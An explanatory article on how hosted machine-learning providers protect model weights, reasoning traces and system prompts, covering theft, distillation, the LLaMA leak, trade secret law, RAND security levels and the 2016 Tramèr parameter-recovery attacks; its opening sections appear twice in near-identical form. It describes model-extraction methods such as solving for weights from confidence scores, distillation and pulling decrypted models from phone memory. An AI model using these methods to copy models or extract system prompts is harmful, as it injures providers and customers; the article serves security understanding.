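# Protecting model intellectual property in hosted machine learning: server-side weights and private inference

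## Hosted models, what is secret about them and who might take it

Hosted inference, also called machine learning as a service, means running a trained machine-learning model on its provider's servers and sending customers the answers but not the model. Most of the leading commercial language models are offered this way, and customers pay by use.

Hosting a trained model on a server keeps the model, usually the provider's most expensive asset, away from people who could copy it. It also lets the provider see every customer's queries, so the provider and its customers each have information to protect, partly from each other.

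### One query, there and back

When a clinic uses a language model to summarise a patient's notes, its software sends the notes to the provider's application programming interface (API), which defines the requests the server accepts and the fields it returns. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the documentation for one such API, says a request can include the conversation so far, the name of the model, any images or audio, and settings such as how random the answer may be. A request often also includes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever built the application that the model should follow whatever the user types. If the clinic bought its application from a software firm, the staff may never see the system prompt.

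On the server, software cuts the notes into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, puts the ratio at about four tokens to every three words. The tokens become lists of numbers, and those lists pass through a series of layers. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write the work of one simple layer as

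g(Aa + B)

where a is the list of numbers arriving from the layer before, A and B are numbers that the network learned in training, and g is a fixed function. A common choice for g is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The learned numbers from all the layers together are the model's weights, or parameters. (Strictly, B holds "biases", but most writers count them in.) The architecture is the plan: how many layers there are, how wide each one is, which fixed functions sit between them. Language models use more elaborate layers than this one, with the same division between a plan that people chose and numbers that training produced. Weights and architecture together are enough to run the model on a new input, and running it is what the word inference means. For the largest models the weights fill terabytes.

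The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, three candidate tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The server draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next.

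Most customers want only the text, but some also want the token probabilities behind it, which providers limit. OpenAI offers log probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and for some models it offers none. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer quotes an error message that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", while others got them from several GPT-5 models with reasoning switched off.

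A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. For the clinic, the trace might list the patient's medicines, check two dates against each other and discard a first attempt at the summary, but the clinic will not see it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting on the company's interface returns the raw trace. Customers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the company's newer models. They also get an encrypted copy of the trace, which their software sends back with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI does not return the text of the reasoning either. Both companies charge for all of the reasoning. This secrecy is fairly new. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning,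 and the Claude 4 models after it returned a summary.

The answer then travels back to the clinic, often a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the words, but the size of each piece can still give an eavesdropper hints about them, so OpenAI pads the pieces with random characters by default.

### What the provider wants to keep

The weights are the most important secret because they capture the computing time, data and training techniques that went into the model. They are also among the easier secrets to guard. RAND points out that few uses of a model require unrestricted access to the whole weights file, and that copying terabytes of data tends to attract notice.

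Architecture is harder to keep secret. Many colleagues need to know it to do their jobs, an engineer can memorize it, and somebody who has the weights can perhaps work it out from their structure. Outsiders can sometimes work out part of it too. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that published benchmark results, a model's outputs and its response times may all reveal something about it. They raise the same concern about know-how in general, meaning the methods of training and data selection that a company has found to work, some of which can be explained in a short conversation.

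Training data is only partly secret, because developers scrape much of it from public pages or buy it from firms that sell to anyone. The sensitive part is what the model has memorised. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes work that recovered exact training passages from GPT-2, an early language model, by querying it. Unusual or oddly formatted text, such as email addresses and phone numbers, is the most exposed.

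A firm that builds its product on somebody else's model may own little besides its system prompt. Zhao and colleagues treat system prompts as commercial assets and review several studies in which researchers reconstructed them from a model's answers.

Reasoning traces are valuable because they make good training material for another model. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives this as the reason for encrypting them, and says unauthorised copiers especially want them.

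That leaves the model's behaviour as a whole, meaning how well it answers across everything people ask of it.

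## Hosted models, what is secret about them and who might take it

In hosted inference, also called machine learning as a service, a provider runs a trained machine-learning model on its own servers and sends customers the answers but not the model itself. Most of the leading commercial language models reach their users this way, and customers pay by use.

Hosting keeps the trained model, usually the provider's most expensive asset, away from people who could copy it. It also lets the provider see every customer's queries. The provider therefore has a model to keep secret and the customers have queries to keep secret, partly from each other.

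### One query, there and back

When a clinic uses a hosted language model to summarise a patient's notes, its software sends the notes to the provider's interface, usually called an API, which defines the requests the server accepts and the fields it returns. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the documentation for one such interface, lists what a request can carry, including the conversation so far, the name of the model, any images or audio, and settings such as how random the answer may be. A request often also includes a system prompt, which gives standing instructions from whoever built the application. The model should follow these regardless of what the user types. If the clinic bought its application from a software firm, the staff may never see the system prompt.

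On the server, software cuts the notes into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, puts the ratio at about four tokens to every three words. The tokens become lists of numbers, and those lists pass through a series of layers. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write the work of one simple layer as

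g(Aa + B)

where a is the list of numbers arriving from the layer before, A and B are numbers that the network learned in training, and g is a fixed function. A common choice for g is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The learned numbers from all the layers together are the model's weights, or parameters. (Strictly, B holds "biases", but most writers count them in.) The architecture is the plan: how many layers there are, how wide each one is, which fixed functions sit between them. Language models use more elaborate layers than this one, with the same division between a plan that people chose and numbers that training produced. Weights and architecture together are enough to run the model on a new input, and running it is what the word inference means. For the largest models the weights fill terabytes.

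The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Three candidate tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The server draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next.

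Most customers only want the text, but some want the model's token probabilities, and providers limit access to them. OpenAI offers log probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and for some models it offers none. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer quotes an error message stating that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", but others got them from several GPT-5 models with reasoning switched off.

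A reasoning model writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. For the clinic, the trace might list the patient's medicines, check two dates against each other and drop a first attempt at the summary. The clinic will not see it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting on the company's interface returns the raw trace. Customers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the company's newer models. They also get an encrypted copy of the trace, which their software sends back with the next message so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning. OpenAI does not return the text of the reasoning either. Both companies charge for all of the reasoning. This secrecy is fairly new. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and that the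 Claude 4 models after it returned a summary.

The answer then travels back to the clinic, often a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the words, but an eavesdropper can still get hints about them from the size of each piece, so OpenAI pads the pieces with random characters by default.

### What the provider wants to keep

The weights are the most important secret because they are the product of all the computing time, data and training techniques that went into the model. They are also among the easier secrets to protect. RAND notes that few uses of a model require unrestricted access to read the whole weights file, and that the file's size makes copying easier to detect.

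Architecture is harder to keep secret. An engineer can memorize it, many colleagues need to know it to do their jobs, and someone who has the weights may be able to infer it from their structure. Outsiders can sometimes work out part of it too. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that published benchmark results, a model's outputs and its response times may all reveal something about it. They raise the same concern about know-how in general, meaning the training and data selection methods that a company has found to work, some of which can be explained in a short conversation.

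Developers scrape much of their training data from public pages or buy it from commercial aggregators, so a provider never had complete control over it. The sensitive part is what the model has memorised. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes work that recovered exact training passages from GPT-2, an early language model, by querying it. Unusual or oddly formatted text, such as email addresses and phone numbers, is the most exposed.

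A firm that builds its product on somebody else's model may own little besides its system prompt. Zhao and colleagues treat system prompts as commercial assets and review several studies that reconstructed them from a model's answers.

Reasoning traces are valuable because they make good training material for another model. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives this as the reason for encrypting them.

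The remaining secret is the model's overall behaviour, meaning how well it answers the full range of requests people make. Calling this a secret is awkward because the provider has to show it to sell it. No single answer reveals much, but a few million collected by one buyer can.

### What the client wants to keep

The clinic has fewer things to protect: the notes, the summary (which repeats half of what is in them) and the reasoning trace, which can contain private information even though the clinic cannot read it.

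Queries may need protecting from several companies, because "the provider" is often more than one. Cohere's *Security Model*, documentation from a seller of hosted language models, names four parties in the path of an ordinary request: the company that supplies the computers, the layer of software that loads and runs the model, the company that made the model, and the operator that connects them. In a conventional set-up, any of them could get at the data, and whoever supplies the computers can read anything in their memory. Courts may also demand queries. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions subpoenas, which can only make a provider hand over queries it can read.

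### Three ways to lose a model

The most direct way to take a model is to steal its weight files. The thief needs access to the machines that store or run the model, or to a person who has that access. RAND lists 38 "attack vectors" for getting at weights, including stolen passwords, unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. The thief gets the model itself, without the provider's monitoring or restrictions. Running it takes computers and knowledge of the architecture, but costs far less than training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast stolen weights with stolen know-how, which can improve every model the thief builds afterwards but is worth little to someone without the computers, data and engineers to use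 it. RAND counts at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. The press reports it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

A customer can calculate some models' weights from the answers to their queries, without breaking in. Scores and logits make this much easier than a bare label such as "cat" does, because they carry more information per query, as *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) explains. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of a two-layer network this way, given outputs in double precision, or roughly sixteen significant digits. Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, such as modern language models, though an attacker may still get parts of the model. Researchers have also recovered a network by recording the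 power consumption of the chip that ran it. Hosting keeps the chip out of customers' reach, whereas *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists physical capture as a particular danger for models that run on customers' own devices.

Another threat is imitation, or distillation without permission. The imitator collects many questions and the model's answers to them, then trains another model to give similar answers. This requires only an ordinary account and plain-text answers. The new model contains none of the original weights and may have a different architecture and be much smaller. Even so, Zhao and colleagues cite research in which imitations matched or passed the original on the relevant benchmarks. In September 2026 three US agencies named six China-based firms as running distillation campaigns against American models, according to eSecurity Planet's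 *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). When RAND consulted security experts two years earlier, most agreed only that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain, though it is now less uncertain for distillation.

Many authors use "model extraction" or "model stealing" for both recovery and imitation, and headline writers use "theft" for both of these and for direct copying of the weights. The distinction matters because securing the server does not stop a customer from recovering or imitating the model through many queries.

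### What counts as a copy

Jagielski and colleagues sort copies by how closely they match the original.

| Kind of copy | What it has to match |
|---|---|
| Exact | The architecture and every single weight |
| Functionally equivalent | The original's output on every possible input |
| High-fidelity | The original's output on inputs of some chosen kind, mistakes included |
| Task-accurate | Only the original's rate of correct answers |

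An attacker who steals the weights file gets an exact copy of the model, but one who only collects its answers cannot determine the exact weights, however many answers they collect, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 2, adds 1 and applies ReLU, and the next layer multiplies the result by 3. An input of 4 becomes 9 and then 27. If the first two numbers are made ten times larger (20 and 10) and the last one ten times smaller (0.3), the same input becomes 90 and then 27 again, and the two versions agree on every other input as well. Reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves the behaviour unchanged. An outsider can therefore recover at best a network that behaves identically to the original, which would serve a thief just as well.

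In the worst case, an attacker cannot feasibly make even a functionally equivalent copy. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, so an attacker has to search for the inputs that give a nonzero output. If each input value can take 256 levels, like a pixel in an ordinary image, a two-layer network only twelve neurons wide can require on the order of 256⁴ (about four billion) queries. Commercial models are not built this way, so the result limits what an attacker can guarantee more than what an attacker can do. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even for someone who holds both sets of weights, so there is no known fast method that always works.

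Fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the original makes mistakes. If a classifier labels 90 out of 100 images correctly, a perfectly faithful copy gets the same ten wrong. A copy that labels 95 correctly is more accurate but less faithful, because it must disagree with the original on at least five images. Which one an attacker prefers depends on their purpose. A competitor who wants a product wants accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish this motive from reconnaissance, where the attacker studies the copy to find inputs that will fool the original, or to work out whose records were in the original's training data. That attacker needs the copy to reproduce the original's errors. The bottom row of the table is the worrying one for a provider concerned about its market, because a rival can take customers with a model that shares no weights with the original.

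### What the two protections cover

Two main techniques let a client use a model without showing the provider the query. Private inference is a family of cryptographic protocols that also keep the weights from the client. Confidential hardware consists of processors that isolate a program and its data from the machine's owner.

Private inference hides the customer's query and answer from the provider. As in ordinary hosting, the customer never receives the weights. In the design described in *Gecko* (2026), the server should learn neither the input nor the output, but the probabilities that the customer receives count as an intended disclosure and "not a breach". Such a protocol does not by itself protect the weight files on the provider's disks from an intruder.

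Confidential hardware protects the client's secrets, and it can also protect the weights by keeping them from the people who own or run the machines. Cohere's stated goal for its version is that none of the four parties in the path can read prompts or responses during inference. Irregular, a security company that wrote a white paper on the subject with Anthropic, presents protecting client data and protecting weights as purposes of the technology. Of the three ways to lose a model, confidential hardware therefore directly addresses only theft of the files.

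Recovery and imitation use the model's answers, which paying customers must be able to read. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that confidential computing reduces the risk of someone stealing the parameters directly, but that the interface with users remains a substantial risk. It says secure systems can help somewhat by restricting which inputs a customer may send and how many, since systematic extraction usually takes many varied or specially made queries.

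## Why providers sell answers and keep the weights

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, then its newest language model, and kept the weights on its own servers. OpenAI (2020) told customers that sales would help pay for its research, that models of this size were too expensive for most firms to run themselves, and that a hosted service would let it respond to misuse. OpenAI did not mention competing developers, though three years later it gave competition as a reason for secrecy.

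### Paying for the training

A provider pays for training before it has sold anything. Suppose training costs $78 million, the figure RAND cites for GPT-4, and the provider charges one cent per thousand tokens when running the model costs half a cent. It must sell about 16 trillion tokens to recover the cost of training. A rival with a copy of the weights doesn't have that cost to recover and can make a profit at 0.6 cents per thousand tokens. Hosting also makes it easy to charge by use, because every request passes through the provider's machines.

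Large models are expensive to run, as OpenAI pointed out. That explains why customers would want a hosted service, but not why the company withheld the weights, since it could have offered both. OpenAI was willing to share the model on the right terms, and in September 2020 it announced that it was licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

### Changing the model and policing its use

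The provider of a hosted model can replace or withdraw it for every customer at once, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the old version indefinitely, faults included.

Customers sometimes want the weights themselves, because a provider can withdraw a hosted model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users less than a week's notice that it would withdraw Codex, its code-writing model. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) objected in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* that about a hundred academic papers had relied on Codex, and that nobody could repeat those experiments without it. OpenAI then kept it available to researchers who applied for access.

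Of its reasons for keeping GPT-3's weights, OpenAI wrote most about misuse. In 2020 it reviewed each customer's application before launch, asking how open-ended it was and who would use it, and it cut off customers who produced spam, harassment or disinformation. Neither control works on someone who has the weights. OpenAI had released GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, in stages, and in a later comment to a US government agency it said it had released the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. That is mildly reassuring about GPT-2 but is weak evidence about GPT-3, which was much more capable.

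By 2025, keeping a model's safeguards in place had become a reason to guard its weights. When Anthropic tightened security for its model Claude Opus 4 that May, it explained that stolen weights could let people use the model without its protections. Some of those protections are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They run on Anthropic's servers, so someone who stole only the weights would not have them. The stolen model would still be trained to refuse such requests, but the thief could retrain it.

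### Keeping rivals from learning the design

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data. It withheld further details of the architecture, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety. It promised more details only to outsiders who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Three years earlier, it had published GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters.

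A firm that publishes its weights may also give away valuable design secrets, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to build the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A firm that knows a method worth one such halving can train the same model for half the computing cost until its rivals find the method too.

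Details that providers withhold still leak. By 2024, RAND could cite a reported training cost for GPT-4 and a rumour that its training data exceeded ten terabytes. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the secrecy is about safety, because OpenAI's two stated reasons, competition and safety, both justify withholding the same information.

### Models inside phone apps

Some developers put the model on the user's device instead. A small model inside a phone app works without a connection, responds fast enough for live video and lets the user's photos stay on the phone. This gives the user most of the privacy that private inference is meant to provide, but it leaves the weights on millions of devices that the developer does not control.

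In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) studied how well developers protected such models in 46,753 Android apps. They collected 12,711 trending and new apps from Google Play, and recently updated apps from two Chinese stores, with 2,192 from Tencent My App and 31,850 from 360 Mobile Assistant. They used software to search each app for machine-learning libraries and model files, and found that 1,468 apps, about 3 per cent, contained a model.

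They then measured how random each model file looked, since encrypted data looks almost perfectly random and an ordinary model file does not. By this test, 602 of the apps, or 41 per cent, did not encrypt their models, so anyone could take a model by downloading and unpacking the app. Only 26 per cent of the apps with models on Google Play protected them, compared with 66 per cent on 360 Mobile Assistant.

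Encryption often failed as well, because the phone has to decrypt the model to run it. Sun and colleagues picked 82 apps that seemed to have encrypted models, installed them on their own phones and tried to copy the decrypted models from the phones' memory. They never got the model to run in 53 of the apps, sometimes because the app required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular region. They recovered the model from 18 of the remaining 29, or 62 per cent, although the paper reports 66 per cent. They also recovered the models from a lending app that had encrypted them twice.

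The damage went beyond 18 apps because many developers bought models from the same few suppliers. Sun and colleagues counted 347 apps that used the same models with the same protection.

The success rate is a rough estimate because the sample of 29 is small and Sun and colleagues chose the Chinese apps partly for their popularity. They also kept their tool simple on purpose, so a more skilled attacker would probably do better. The models they recovered were tiny by today's standards, at most 20 megabytes. Still, the customer's device has to hold usable weights to run a model of any size.

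Face++, a Chinese seller of face-recognition software, charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of devices, with no way to count them. A licence that required each phone to check in with the company first cost $10,000 for up to 10,000 phones. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one shared by twelve companies. Some of this sharing was probably illegal. A hosted provider avoids the problem because it can count every request.

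Stolen models could also help people fool security checks. Of the apps with models, 872 could test whether a camera was pointed at a live person or at something else, such as a photograph, and more than 100 offered banking or loans. An attacker with a copy of such a model can practise fooling it in private. Sun and colleagues warned twelve large companies whose apps had exposed models. Five replied, and two of them said they had no practical way to protect the models.

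### The LLaMA leak

Meta lost control of a much larger model in 2023 without anyone breaking into its servers. In February it announced LLaMA, a language model, and gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case. On Friday 3 March, according to CyberScoop, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies soon spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down, and someone proposed adding a BitTorrent link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each approved researcher had received a complete copy, so a single leaked copy was enough to release the whole model.

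In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask whether Meta had considered offering LLaMA through an API instead. Hawley's office published the letter as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023). The senators also pointed out that LLaMA wrote a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and begs for money, while ChatGPT, OpenAI's hosted chatbot, refused.

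The senators argued that a provider can change a hosted model when it discovers abuse, whereas LLaMA "will always be available" to anyone who wants it for crime. They did not think hosting prevented misuse, and they listed malware, phishing and fraud that people had carried out with ChatGPT. They also accepted that full access to a model allows research and testing that are harder with a closed one.

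In March, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice to take down a program that helped people download the leaked weights. In July, less than five months after the leak, it published the weights of a successor, Llama 2. Anyone who accepted the licence could download them and use them commercially, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta first. In 2024 Meta did the same with a 405-billion-parameter model. The leak is therefore weak evidence about lost sales, since Meta was not selling access to LLaMA and soon gave its successors away. But two years after Llama 2, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

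### What the law protects

Trade secret law gives providers another reason to keep weights on a server. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because others do not know it, provided that the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A European Union directive from the same year sets a similar test. Unlike a patent, which expires and requires the applicant to publish a description of the invention, trade secret protection needs no registration and lasts as long as the information stays secret.

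A firm that is careless with its weights can therefore lose its legal claim to them. Access controls, logs and confidentiality agreements make theft harder, and a company can also use them in court as evidence that it took reasonable measures to protect its weights. A developer who shipped an unencrypted model inside a free app would probably struggle to show this. US trade secret law permits reverse engineering, which means taking apart a lawfully obtained product to see how it works. The European directive also permits it, unless the person has a valid legal duty not to do it.

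Trade secret law applies less clearly to someone who only sends queries. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A US appeals court held that taking so many quotes could count as misappropriating the secret database behind the site, even though anyone could look up a quote there. A provider could make the same argument about a customer who collects millions of answers, though the case concerned a database rather than a trained model. Most providers also forbid such copying in their terms of use.

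Trade secret law is not much help after a leak like Meta's. The owner can sue whoever broke a promise of confidentiality, but a court cannot make the weights secret again once they have spread widely.

Copyright would be more useful at that point, because it protects published works, but it is unclear whether it covers weights. US copyright requires a human author and some creativity. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that hard work alone is not enough. People choose a model's architecture and training data, but a training algorithm sets the billions of numbers in the file. A provider could argue that US law defines a computer program broadly enough to include weights, or that its staff's choices shaped the result creatively. Meta assumed in its notice to GitHub that it owned a copyright in LLaMA, but GitHub's compliance did not settle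 whether it did. European law has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment to make, but it covers collections of items that a user can look up individually, and individual weights mean little on their own.

Other people may also have claims on the weights. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics. The same month the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training. Because ownership is so uncertain, a provider is in a stronger position if it can show that it kept the weights secret.

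### Theft from the server

Keeping weights on a server limits how many people can get at them, but some employees and contractors still need access, and intruders can pose as them. RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. The experts disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Some thought a company had to limit access to a few dozen people at most to secure its weights, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

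RAND sorts defences into five security levels according to the attackers they should stop.

| Level | Attackers the defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

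In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach. Hosting is part of the difficulty, because customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the provider cannot disconnect the machines that run it. Spare copies of the weights are easier to isolate, and at SL5 a company would keep them on a network with no outside connection.

Companies say little in public about which security level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. Both estimates come from outsiders, but the two sources agree that a determined state could probably break in.

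Anthropic has published more than most providers about how it protects its weights. Its May 2025 measures included over 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One requires two people to approve any access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At a limit of one megabyte a second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to copy, while customers' answers, at a few kilobytes each, would pass easily. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it still had work to do on more sophisticated insider threats.

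Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It makes a similar recommendation for models that can automate top-level research, and adds that controls on misuse should then bind even the chief executive. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped to add protections while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true of pausing development, but it is a weaker reason to leave weights exposed, since a company's security protects its own weights whatever its rivals do. The company does promise to research ways to stop the best-resourced attackers and to keep comprehensive logs of its internal AI development.

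According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology, and in April 2026 unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Neither incident, as described, gave the intruders a copy of the weights. The absence of a well-known theft of weights from a leading laboratory's servers is only weak evidence that none has happened, because many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

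### The case for publishing weights

A company that does not make its money by selling access to models has less reason to keep its weights private, and some firms publish theirs. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Zuckerberg wrote that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models was not its business. He also wanted to avoid building Meta's products on a competitor's closed system, and expected outside developers to improve the tools around an open one. He answered the concern that China would benefit by arguing that its spies could probably steal closed models anyway. That argument is strongest for states, because a closed server still keeps the weights from ordinary competitors and criminals, who could download them if they were open.

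Chinese developers have embraced open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers say this is helping China close the gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A company can also publish some models and host others. OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025 but kept its strongest models on its servers. The debate over which approach is better continues, and in August 2026 *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered an open letter on the importance of open-weight models.

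Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* how much researchers lose when they can only send queries. With the weights, an auditor can examine the model's internal calculations, use them to search for inputs that make it fail, and retrain it to see whether it has abilities it normally does not show. An auditor who can only send queries can find a bad answer but has much more trouble working out why the model gave it or how many others there are. Providers grant some outsiders special access. OpenAI had a programme for academics in 2020, but it was starting with very few of its tens of thousands of applicants, and the company chose who got in.

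Customers also lose some control when the provider keeps the weights. A hospital that holds a model's weights can run the model on its own computers, test one version thoroughly and keep using it for years. With a hosted model, the hospital has to trust the provider to say when the model has changed.

Publishing a model's weights makes inspection possible, but someone still has to do the inspecting. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing safety tests suit closed models and miss risks particular to open ones. They reviewed the testing of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their proposed standards, and most met none.

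## Recovering parameters through a paid interface: BigML and Amazon in 2016, OpenAI in 2024

In 2016, customers of several commercial services could work out a model's weights from its answers. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used only ordinary queries to copy models on Amazon's machine-learning service and on BigML, a smaller service whose users could charge one another for predictions. They attacked models they had trained in their own accounts, and reported the results to the affected companies in February 2016.

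### Scores as equations

The models on these services were small. One common type was logistic regression, which might take a list of numbers about a loan applicant and return the probability that the applicant will repay. Its formula is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where x is the list of inputs, w holds one weight for each input, and β is one further number. The expression w·x means multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the results. The service keeps w and β secret and returns the probability, which Tramèr and colleagues call a confidence value.

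A customer who sends a query knows x, and the answer gives the probability, so only w and β are unknown. Each probability corresponds to exactly one value of w·x + β (a probability of 0.5, for instance, means that w·x + β is 0), so every answer gives a linear equation in the secret parameters. A model with d inputs has d + 1 of these parameters, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them, as long as none is redundant.

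Across the two-class data sets that Tramèr and colleagues tried, recovering the parameters took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service. The number of queries depends on how many inputs the model has, not on how much data it was trained on, so a larger training set does not make the model harder to recover.

Small neural networks could also be copied, but their equations are not linear, so a computer has to search for weights that fit the answers. For a network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

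Decision trees, BigML's speciality, needed a different approach. A tree applies a series of tests to the input (such as whether the applicant is over 40) and ends at one of a fixed set of outcomes, each with its own label and score. The scores do not vary smoothly with the input, so they give no useful equations. But an exact score often belongs to only one outcome, so it reveals the path that a query took through the tree. BigML also answered queries with some inputs left blank, which made the trees considerably easier to map.

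| Service and model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Adults' incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Copying the two Amazon models cost 7 and 15 cents. On BigML the cost depended on what the model's owner charged, but anyone who wanted more than 1,150 predictions from the credit model would have saved money by copying it first.

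These models were stand-ins trained on public data, and Tramèr and colleagues could look up much of what they needed to know about the model types in the services' documentation. That makes the attacks less impressive but hardly less worrying for the services, because their paying customers could read the same documentation.

A copy of a model can also expose the people in the original's training data. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model by querying it about 20,600 times per face, or roughly 800,000 times for all forty people it was trained to recognise. Tramèr and colleagues made an approximate copy of that model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all forty faces from the copy without querying the original again.

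### Withholding or rounding the scores

The obvious defence is to return only the label, such as "will repay", without the score. The attacker then has no equations to solve, but can still train a copy of the model on the labels. Tramèr and colleagues measured how many queries that takes.

Without confidence scores, copying a two-class linear model took 827 queries on average, and the copy matched the original on over 99 per cent of inputs. Models with more classes took an average of 26,000 queries to pass 99.9 per cent, about a hundred times as many as with scores. Small neural networks took 108,200 queries to reach 98 or 99 per cent, and Tramèr and colleagues were unsure whether copying them would still be cheaper than paying for predictions as an ordinary customer. They did not try copying decision trees without scores.

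Withholding scores made copying slower and easier to notice, but models this small were still cheap to copy. The price rose a hundredfold from a starting point of a few cents. At the $0.0001 that Amazon charged per prediction, 26,000 queries cost $2.60 and 108,200 cost less than $11.

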